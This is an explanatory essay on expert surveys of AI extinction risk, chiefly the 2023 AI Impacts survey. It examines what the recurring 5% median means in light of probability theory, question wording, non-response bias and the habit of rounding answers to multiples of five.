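# Expert probability estimates of AI extinction risk and what a 5% answer means

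## What the 5% figure says and what it leaves out

AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists have estimated how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad. The best-known source of these estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sent to researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median probability given for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

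The 5% figure summarises thousands of guesses about something that has never happened, even though it looks like the failure rate of a machine part. Reading it correctly takes some philosophy of probability and some elementary statistics.

### Probability without a track record

For coin tosses and car insurance, probability means the share of many similar cases that turn out a certain way. An insurer who puts the yearly risk of a claim at 5% can check the figure by counting claims. There is no comparable set of human extinctions to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the "problem of the single case". If probability is just observed frequency, then a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and held that the "probability of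 death" of one particular person has no meaning. By his standard, a 5% chance of human extinction has no meaning either.

People who give such estimates usually mean a degree of belief, which is how confident one person is that the event will happen. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon estimated a 70% chance of survival. Nobody had done the operation before, so no survival rate existed, but the patient could still learn from the number how confident the surgeon was.

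The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea precise by tying it to betting. A person's degree of belief in an event is 5% if she is equally willing to buy or sell, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. That £5 is her fair price, and it corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 against. At that price she expects neither gain nor loss, since 0.05 × £95 − 0.95 × £5 = 0.

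Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. If she sells a ticket on "extinction at any time" for less than she will pay for one on "extinction within 100 years", an opponent can trade both with her and profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the usual argument is that a rational person's probabilities must rule it out. Orthodox subjectivists who follow de Finetti require little more than this consistency and a rule for updating on new evidence, so one person can say 0.01% and another 99% without either making a logical error.

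Extinction is awkward to bet on because the winner couldn't use the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain whose bet would have paid a million pounds if the world had ended during the solar eclipse of August 1999. The standard solution is to define a person's degree of belief as the price she regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever makes it. This avoids the problem, but it also removes the financial incentive to estimate carefully.

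Later events won't do much to check the number either. Heart surgeons soon had more patients and could compare their forecasts with survival rates. But suppose one expert puts the probability of extinction this century at 5%, another puts it at 0.05%, and humanity survives the century. Survival had a probability of 0.95 under the first estimate and 0.9995 under the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 1.05.

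A questionnaire collects a stated probability, the number a person writes down, which may not match what she believes. She may not have one exact belief to report. Someone who would buy the £100 ticket at £1 and sell it only at £15 still has to enter a single figure. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

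### What a median asserts about a group

Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, or total divided by nine, is 11%. The share at or above a threshold of 5% is 56% (five of the nine), and the share at or above 10% is 44% (four of the nine). If the highest answer changed from 50% to 95%, the mean would rise to 16%, but the median and both shares would stay the same.

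A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. It does not mean that they agreed or that most of them answered 5%, and it does not show how far the other answers were from 5%.

The median of the 2023 answers on long-run outcomes was 5%, which doesn't show how high many of the answers were. The mean was 9%, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. Since at least half must also have given 5% or less, at least 8% gave exactly 5%. Answers cluster on round values, so the wording of a threshold matters. Grace and colleagues describe the same set of shares in one place as people who gave "at least" a 10% chance and in another as people who gave "greater than" 10%. The many people who answered exactly 10% belong only to the first group.

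### Five things a figure has to specify

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), one number for the risk of extinction can be useful if readers know what period it covers, how it assumes people will deploy AI, what evidence it rests on and exactly which outcome it refers to. To interpret a survey answer, readers need to know what outcome and cause the question specified, its time limit, any condition it set, and who answered.

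Estimates of AI extinction risk don't all refer to the same outcome. Ezra Karger, who worked on a 2022 forecasting tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about human extinction and about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity or more within five years. AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 12% for the lesser catastrophe. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose their say over what happens.

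One argument for the wider wording comes from the philosopher Greaves, who in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* rejects defining existential catastrophe as simply the extinction of the species, in part because humanity is bound to die out at some point anyway. But with the wider wording, as AI Impacts concedes in the *FAQ* on its methods, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for literal extinction. The group sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster. A person could give 5% to extinction or disempowerment and well under 1% to everybody dying.

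The 5% figure also leaves out how extinction would happen. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents one of three wordings of the extinction question. One covers "future AI advances" in general, including people using AI to build weapons as well as AI escaping control. Another covers only human inability to control advanced AI systems. The narrower question got the higher median, 10% against 5%. It would be inconsistent for one person to give both answers, since the broader question includes the narrower one, but here different people gave them. Neither wording describes how the catastrophe would unfold. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained about this in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This does limit what the number can explain, since two people who both answer 5% may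 have different catastrophes in mind, such as an engineered plague and a power-seeking machine, and would want quite different precautions.

Only the third wording sets a time limit, "within the next 100 years". Extinction within a century cannot be more likely than extinction at any time, so AI Impacts reasons that a median of 5% for the century implies at least 5% for all time. If the 5% is for all time, though, the risk for the century could be lower. Shorter limits change the meaning drastically. In September 2026 Axios reported on AI researchers who publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, while a 5% risk that recurred every decade would add up to 40% by the century's end.

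A condition is something the respondent must take for granted before answering. In the long-run question, the one with the unbroken series of 5% medians, AI Impacts tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. By its definition HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition sets aside tasks, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and it concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. To turn a conditional estimate into an overall one, a person needs the rule

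P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe given HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe given no HLMI).

A respondent might think that HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and that the risk is 10% if it arrives and zero if it doesn't. That respondent should answer 10% to the conditional question and 5% to the unconditional one.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey and objected in Scientific American that not every researcher takes the arrival of HLMI as given. His objection holds for the long-run question. It is weaker against the 5% figure, because the question about "future AI advances" doesn't depend on HLMI arriving and its median is also 5%. Respondents might still have assumed that HLMI would arrive, since that question comes at the end of the survey, after the long-run one.

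The 5% figure also depends on which experts are asked. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published AI research, and Grace and colleagues note that they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had proved unusually accurate, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their question was narrower than AI Impacts', so the two medians are not directly comparable.

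In conversation, people leave out most of these details and just give their p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for arriving at a number. From a p(doom) alone, the listener knows only that the cause is AI and whose estimate it is, and has to guess the rest. Axios lists one AI safety scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. Some of that gap is disagreement, but some may be there because the two are answering different questions.

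### Two press readings of the 2023 survey

When the 2023 results came out, Gizmodo ran the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Another press report on the same survey said that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. The two reports give readers nearly opposite impressions of the field.

Gizmodo's headline gives the right number but leaves out most of the context needed to interpret it. It doesn't mention disempowerment, so a broad class of disasters becomes literal extinction. It also doesn't say that 5% is a median, so a wide spread of answers becomes a single verdict from "researchers". The article's first sentence is even less accurate. It gives a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about loss of control had a median of 10%.

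The claim that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance is wrong because it mistakes the median answer for a share of researchers. The data don't fit the claim, however "high" is defined. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad outcomes. For the question about future AI advances, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which are enough to refute the claim. Half of the answers are 5% or lower, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must contribute at least the remaining 13.7 points, so they average at least 27%.

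Other coverage made smaller errors. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", though the means ranged from 9% to 19% depending on the question. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48% of participants see a 5% chance. That figure is 48% of only the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and they gave 5% or more. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was more accurate than most, since it reported "5% or greater" and included the condition that AI first becomes smarter than humans.

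In the 2023 survey, at least half of the AI researchers who answered the general question put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time, at 5% or more. A headline is too short to include all of those qualifications. Even the full result doesn't explain why answers centre on 5% in survey after survey, what the figure means as a measure of expert belief or of the danger itself, or how anyone could track a change in expert opinion.

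## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

The 5% figure in the headlines of January 2024 came from the third round of the AI Impacts survey, which ran in October 2023. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, circulated a preprint that January and published the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They also made the questions and anonymised answers public.

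### Invitations, payment and random assignment

The organisers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 people. At least one question was answered by 2,778 of them, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

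AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone for completing the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. The result was somewhat surprising, because one of the organisers had written after the 2022 round, in a comment on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, that payment probably hadn't made much difference. The payment was also meant to attract researchers who didn't feel strongly enough about AI risk to take part without it.

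The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers and their institutions, so a recipient who followed the links or knew the names could have guessed that the survey covered risk.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. Everyone got the long-run question and, near the end, one of the three extinction questions. About half got the general version, and about a quarter got each of the other two. Because the questions were assigned randomly, each group is a fair sample of all the respondents, and differences between the groups' answers come from the wording or from chance.

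### Four questions and their answers

For the long-run question of how good or bad the effect of HLMI on humanity would be, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. The mean answers were 23% for extremely good, 29% for on balance good, 21% for neutral, 18% for on balance bad and 9% for extremely bad.

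The three direct questions asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment and differed in the cause and in the time limit.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
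| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column both as the share of respondents who answered "at least" 10% and as the share who answered "more than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because the median answer to the question about control was exactly 10%. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

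The medians of 5% and 10% make the groups look further apart than they were. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If about another three in every hundred had done so, the median for that question would also have been 10%.

The same people gave lower answers to the long-run question than to the direct ones, even though the long-run question assumed that HLMI would arrive. Unlike the direct questions, it also offered a milder option, "on balance bad".

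### Hope and fear in the same people

Most of the 58% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were still optimists, in that they thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. In the whole sample, 68% were optimists in this sense, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Multiplying the two shares gives about a third of all respondents, which is more than half of the 58%.

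Conversely, of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the whole sample, 64% put some probability on both extremes. AI Impacts summed this up as "few confident optimists or pessimists". Respondents also disagreed a great deal with each other. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

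The organisers also asked some respondents how far other people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. 44% answered "to a large extent", and another 11% chose "almost entirely". Yet 70% of those asked about research priorities thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. Many researchers apparently think AI risk deserves concern, even if much of the public's worry comes from misunderstanding.

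### Differences by background and prior thought

Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on these questions, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. On the long-run question, all of these groups had a median of 5%.

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. Citation counts support this. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes, almost the same as the 58% in the full sample. But the share was slightly lower among people with more time in their current field. It was 54% among those with at least five years, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. Fewer than half of the last group answered 5% or more, so their median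 was below 5%. This group is probably small, since the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, and the dip could be partly chance.

The organisers also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the direct questions was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little". The survey's example of "a little" was "It has come up in conversation a few times", so the second group had almost no prior engagement with the topic.

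After a likely correction to one table in the paper, 41% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little, which is a modest difference. The table lists the first figure as 71%, but that can't be right, because another table gives that group's median for extremely bad outcomes as 5%. The 71% was almost certainly swapped with the 41% listed for extremely good outcomes.

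The difference is hard to interpret in either case. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worry may lead them to think about it. Grace and colleagues make the same point.

### The 85% who did not answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three direct questions about extinction, and counts 95% as having answered theirs. It counts 97% as having answered the long-run question. Critics have sometimes said that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions, but they misread the random assignment. The question about the next 100 years got 655 answers from 2,778 respondents, and a reader who doesn't know that the others got a different version could conclude that three quarters skipped it. The criticism was slightly more justified in 2022, when the two direct questions then in use had only 149 and 162 answers.

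Non-response bias is a more serious worry. In January 2024, a commenter called lilly argued under the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that researchers who don't care about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. The commenter pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%, and thought a rate of 15% was too low to conclude much about what AI researchers in general believe.

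Grace and colleagues defend their response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. But lilly had already rejected this kind of argument, rightly, because it shows only that a 15% response rate is normal. A normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample, so the question is whether the people who answered think differently from those who didn't.

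The organisers checked some of that by looking up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps probably don't affect the 5% much. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median answer. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would raise the result.

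None of this measures what the non-respondents think about AI risk, so a commenter in the same forum discussion considered how much response bias could distort the results. If researchers who put extinction or something similar at 10% or more had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a reported share of 40% for this group would correspond to a true share of about 20%. The commenter thought a threefold effect implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress, and guessed that the true share was between 30% and 50%.

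By the same arithmetic, the median is more vulnerable to selection effects. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 42% answered less. If the first group were 1.37 times as likely to take part as the second, the two groups would be equal in size among all the researchers invited. Response rates of about 17% and 13% would produce that ratio, and any larger gap would pull the median below 5%. Differences of that size did occur between junior and senior researchers. The claim that a large minority sees a substantial risk is much more robust. Researchers who gave at least 10% made up 38% of respondents, and they would have to have been about five and a half times as likely to take part as the rest for their true share to be 10%.

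A bias of 1.37 could arise if worried people were keener to take part. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them answered 5% or more to the long-run question, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too. AI Impacts also tested for this bias more directly by looking at people who had barely thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have joined because of it. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

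People who can hardly remember considering the question give the same median as everyone else. This is the best evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5%, but it also means the number may owe little to the respondents' expertise. The forum reply makes the same point, and describes the lack of thought as a much larger complication than the response rate.

Sceptics who refused to take part could also bias the results. Dietterich, for example, read the questions and then declined. Few people can have dropped out halfway for this reason, because so many finished. Another 492 opened the survey and left without answering anything, but AI Impacts thinks many of them had probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up. Some of those who never opened the survey may also have refused on principle. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, mentions a tiny informal poll that might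 put such refusals at around 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the true figure is so high. If it were, and if all of those people would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents.

Nobody has yet tested that last condition. lilly suggested inviting a smaller sample of about 4,000 and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people responded. She has since listed paying some respondents much more as a way to measure the bias. The 5% figure could be a little too high as an estimate for the whole field, but there is no good evidence yet that it is far too high.

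### Complaints about funding, framing and vagueness

Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American soon after the results came out, partly over AI Impacts' funding. The organisation has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to see AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field were uneasy about letting effective altruism set the agenda.

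Grace told the magazine that this kind of criticism is "probably hard to head off". She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the later FAQ, AI Impacts adds that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias.

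These replies are reasonable but only partly answer the concern. Because the data are public, it is hard to see how a funder could have distorted the answers, but a funder's interests can still influence which questions get asked. Dietterich's main complaint was about the choice of questions. He thought many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focused on how much to worry, and he would have preferred a careful analysis of particular risks.

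The questionnaire also asked about risks other than extinction. Half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Their greatest concern was false information such as deepfakes, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. For worsening inequality, the figure was 71%. The paper therefore also reports what AI researchers think about present-day harms, although the headlines left those results out.

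Van Erven regretted taking part for a different reason. Besides the missing mechanism, he complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He feared that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that the topic should "definitely have at least one survey". She also thought the different concerns together make a general case for being careful, so one need not distract from another.

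This addresses only half of van Erven's objection. It defends asking the question but doesn't make the answers any more specific. His regret also shows that a person can enter a probability for something they consider baseless speculation. Respondents could skip every question except the long-run one, so a sceptic who wanted to finish the survey had to enter percentages there. Entering 0% for extremely bad outcomes would have expressed certainty that they wouldn't happen, rather than the view that the question had no sensible answer.

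Dietterich doubted that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their figures. AI Impacts hardly disputes this. Its FAQ calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and says that analysing the issues more closely is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It defends collecting them on two grounds. First, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Second, governments have to rely on some guess about the future whenever they decide how to regulate a technology, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. The first argument requires only that respondents answered honestly, but the second also requires their answers to be somewhat accurate, which the survey can't establish.

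Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned the choice of venues. The organisers had expanded the survey from two venues to six but left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. They found that authors from the four new venues answered much like authors from the original two, but this doesn't address Mitchell's objection, because the new venues are not ethics conferences either. The result describes people who publish mainly technical work. Mitchell had ignored her invitation, as she does with most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that busy senior people were missing for the same reason. Senior people did respond less often, but judging by citation counts, they would not have changed the result much.

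### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

The strongest objection to the usual reading of the 5% is that, as AI Impacts concedes, the answers mix extinction with disempowerment. The long-run question doesn't isolate extinction either, since it mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Grace and colleagues note that the long-run and direct questions got similar answers. They take this as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or a comparable loss of power. That may be so, but the similarity can't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was, because the direct questions combine it with loss of power. Asking more people or raising the response rate wouldn't show this either.

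Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as "severe disempowerment of the human species". One of the survey's eleven scenarios was that near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% of those who rated it thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Two researchers who agree about what is likely to happen could still answer 10% and 1%, if the first counts permanent economic powerlessness as disempowerment and the second counts only a machine takeover.

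AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover any future that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive, and argues that the distinction isn't important for many purposes. That choice is defensible if the aim is to learn whether researchers fear an irreversible catastrophe. But AI Impacts acknowledges in the FAQ that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if the word "extinction" brings different causes to mind. The paper uses similar language in the heading of its section on the three direct questions, "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", although none of its respondents answered that question.

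## Why so many answers fall on 5%

AI researchers' median answer has repeatedly been exactly 5%, even though they disagree about what "disempowerment" covers and how likely it is. Heaping, the tendency of answers to cluster on round values such as 0, 5, 10 and 50%, explains much of this. When a large cluster falls in the middle of the answers, the median equals that cluster's value and can stay there even if many people change their minds.

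### The size of the pile

For the long-run question in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. So about 20%, or roughly 535 of the 2,704 respondents, answered at least 5% but less than 10%. Because about 42% answered below 5%, this group runs from the 42nd to the 62nd percentile and includes the median.

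Between 8% and 20% of respondents wrote exactly 5%. The lower figure is the minimum consistent with the median, and the upper figure assumes that nobody wrote 6, 7, 8 or 9%. The true share is probably nearer 20%, because people seldom write those numbers.

Grace and colleagues also break down the answers to the same question by sector, region and amount of prior thought, and 32 of the 35 resulting medians across the five outcomes are multiples of five. One of the exceptions, 17.5%, is the median when the two middle answers are 15% and 20%. Respondents have a reason to use round numbers here, because their five answers must add up to 100%, and 5% is the smallest nonzero share if they divide it in multiples of five. But the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment have no such requirement, and their medians are also round, at 5% and 10%.

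The median answer to the long-run question in 2023 was 5%, and it would have risen only if another 12 of every 100 respondents had answered 10% or more. For the direct questions, a much smaller shift could have moved the median. AI Impacts mentions, in a discussion of people who drop out, that the 45th percentile of those answers is also 5%. Across the three wordings combined, about 46.5% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the answers of 5% end by about the 53rd percentile.

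In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents to the long-run question gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%, and 48% gave at least 10%. If another three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of a lower figure, the reported median would have been 10% rather than 5%.

### From 5% to 10% in one step

The median answer to the question about human inability to control advanced AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question, although the shares of people answering at least 10% were 51% and 47%. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so a gap of four percentage points in those shares was enough to double the median. With 1,321 people answering one question and 661 the other, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

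Still, some of the difference is probably real. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the two sets of answers were about equally spread out. The much smaller 2022 samples also gave medians of 10% and 5%. So the wording about control probably raises the answers, but "about a fifth higher on average" describes the effect better than "twice as high".

The same caution applies to the people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, whose median on the direct questions was 9%. Hardly anyone answers 9%, so a median there means the group split almost evenly between lower answers and answers of 10% or more. In the whole sample, whose median was 5%, 46.5% answered 10% or more. The medians suggest a much larger difference than these shares do.

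### What economists know about rounding

Most of the research on rounded probabilities uses the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of people aged about 50 and over. The survey asks for the "percent chance" of events such as living to 75 or losing a job within a year. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the 2006 responses, with some people rounding much more coarsely than others.

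Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the work to seven rounds between 2002 and 2014. Each round had about 16,000 to 20,400 respondents, and the average person gave 107 answers over the whole period. In each round, only 2–4% of people gave any answer between 6 and 94 that wasn't a multiple of five.

Answers about the chance of moving to a nursing home show how strong the habit of rounding is. Of 74,696 answers, 43% were 0 or 100, and 12% were exactly 50. The values 5, 15, 85 and 95 together accounted for 6.0%. The forty values from 1 to 24 and from 76 to 99 that aren't multiples of five accounted for 2.3% in total. On average, people gave a value such as 5 or 15 about 26 times as often as one such as 7 or 13.

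About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about one in twenty did the opposite. A person who would use only 40%, 50% or 60% for a fairly likely event may still distinguish 5% from 10% for an unlikely one, so people who see a low but noticeable risk of extinction often answer 5%.

People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, so AI researchers may round less than the American public, but their medians show that they still round. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much AI progress would have been lost with half as much of some input. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

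Giustinelli and colleagues also developed a way to interpret rounded answers. They first judge how finely a person rounds from her answers to many questions. Someone whose answers about her finances include 5, 85, 30 and 60 would count as rounding at least as finely as to the nearest five near the ends of the scale and the nearest ten in the middle. They then replace each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it, so her 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5%. They require at least two pieces of evidence before treating anyone as a fine rounder, because treating a coarse rounder as a fine one could produce a range that excludes what she actually believes, while the opposite mistake only makes the range wider than necessary.

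If the AI researchers who answered 5% were rounding to the nearest five, the median of the group's underlying beliefs could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%, even if those who gave lower or higher answers were rounding to the nearest ten. The decimal place in a figure such as 57.8% comes from counting respondents and doesn't make their answers more precise. AI Impacts collected several probabilities from each respondent, so its public data would allow a rough version of the same exercise.

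A rounded answer doesn't show why the person rounded it. Manski and Molinari suggested that some people round to keep communication simple and others to convey that they have only partial knowledge. A researcher who rounds for simplicity may believe 4.6% and write 5%. One with only partial knowledge may have nothing more definite in mind than "low", in which case even a range of 2.5% to 7.5% would be too precise.

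### When a number stands for a phrase

The psychologists Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (1999) that some people who answer 50% to a probability question mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea. They started from surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got unexpectedly many answers of 50%. In two studies, this excess appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they were given a scale with explicit options.

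Later work supports this reading. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, describe people who use "50" to express the phrase "fifty-fifty" without intending the number. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treat the excess 50s as a problem for anyone who relies on such judgements and look for ways to redistribute them over the rest of the scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, report that health surveys get fewer "fifty-fifty" answers with visual scales than with open-ended questions.

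AI Impacts' extinction questions were open-ended, so some respondents may have answered 50% to mean "I don't know." *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* reports that 9% of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance, and a few of them may have meant this. Their answers would hardly affect the median, but each answer of 50% adds ten times as much to the mean as an answer of 5% does.

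Some respondents may use 5% loosely to mean "unlikely but not negligible", much as people use "fifty-fifty". The comparison is imperfect because "fifty-fifty" is a stock phrase and English has no such phrase for 5%. Still, someone who thinks extinction is improbable but that writing zero would be irresponsible needs a small number, and 5 is the smallest available to people who answer in multiples of five. AI Impacts discusses a similar concern in its FAQ, that respondents unused to probabilities may write 5% when 0.01% or even 0.000001% would better express their view.

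### Four explanations and their predictions

Many experts might answer 5% because they round to it, use it as shorthand for a phrase like "unlikely but possible", copy other experts or actually agree. The rest of the answers would look different under each explanation.

If respondents are rounding, there should be gaps on either side of 5%, and answers to questions unrelated to extinction should also cluster on round numbers. Of the 35 medians, 32 are round numbers, which fits this explanation, as does what is known about the Health and Retirement Study. Rounding could explain why the median is a round number, but not why it is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

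Real agreement among researchers would explain why so many answers fall on 5%, but it would also put the answers close together, and they vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the spread among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general direct question in 2023, for comparison with the language models it tested. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, was 23 percentage points. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0% to the long-run question and nearly half answered 10% or more, so at most 27% gave an answer in between.

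A weaker kind of agreement would be a median that stays about the same across surveys, even though individual answers vary widely. The repeated medians of 5% support this, but a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 does not. They invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. Their somewhat different wording may explain the gap, but that would mean the median depends on how the question is worded.

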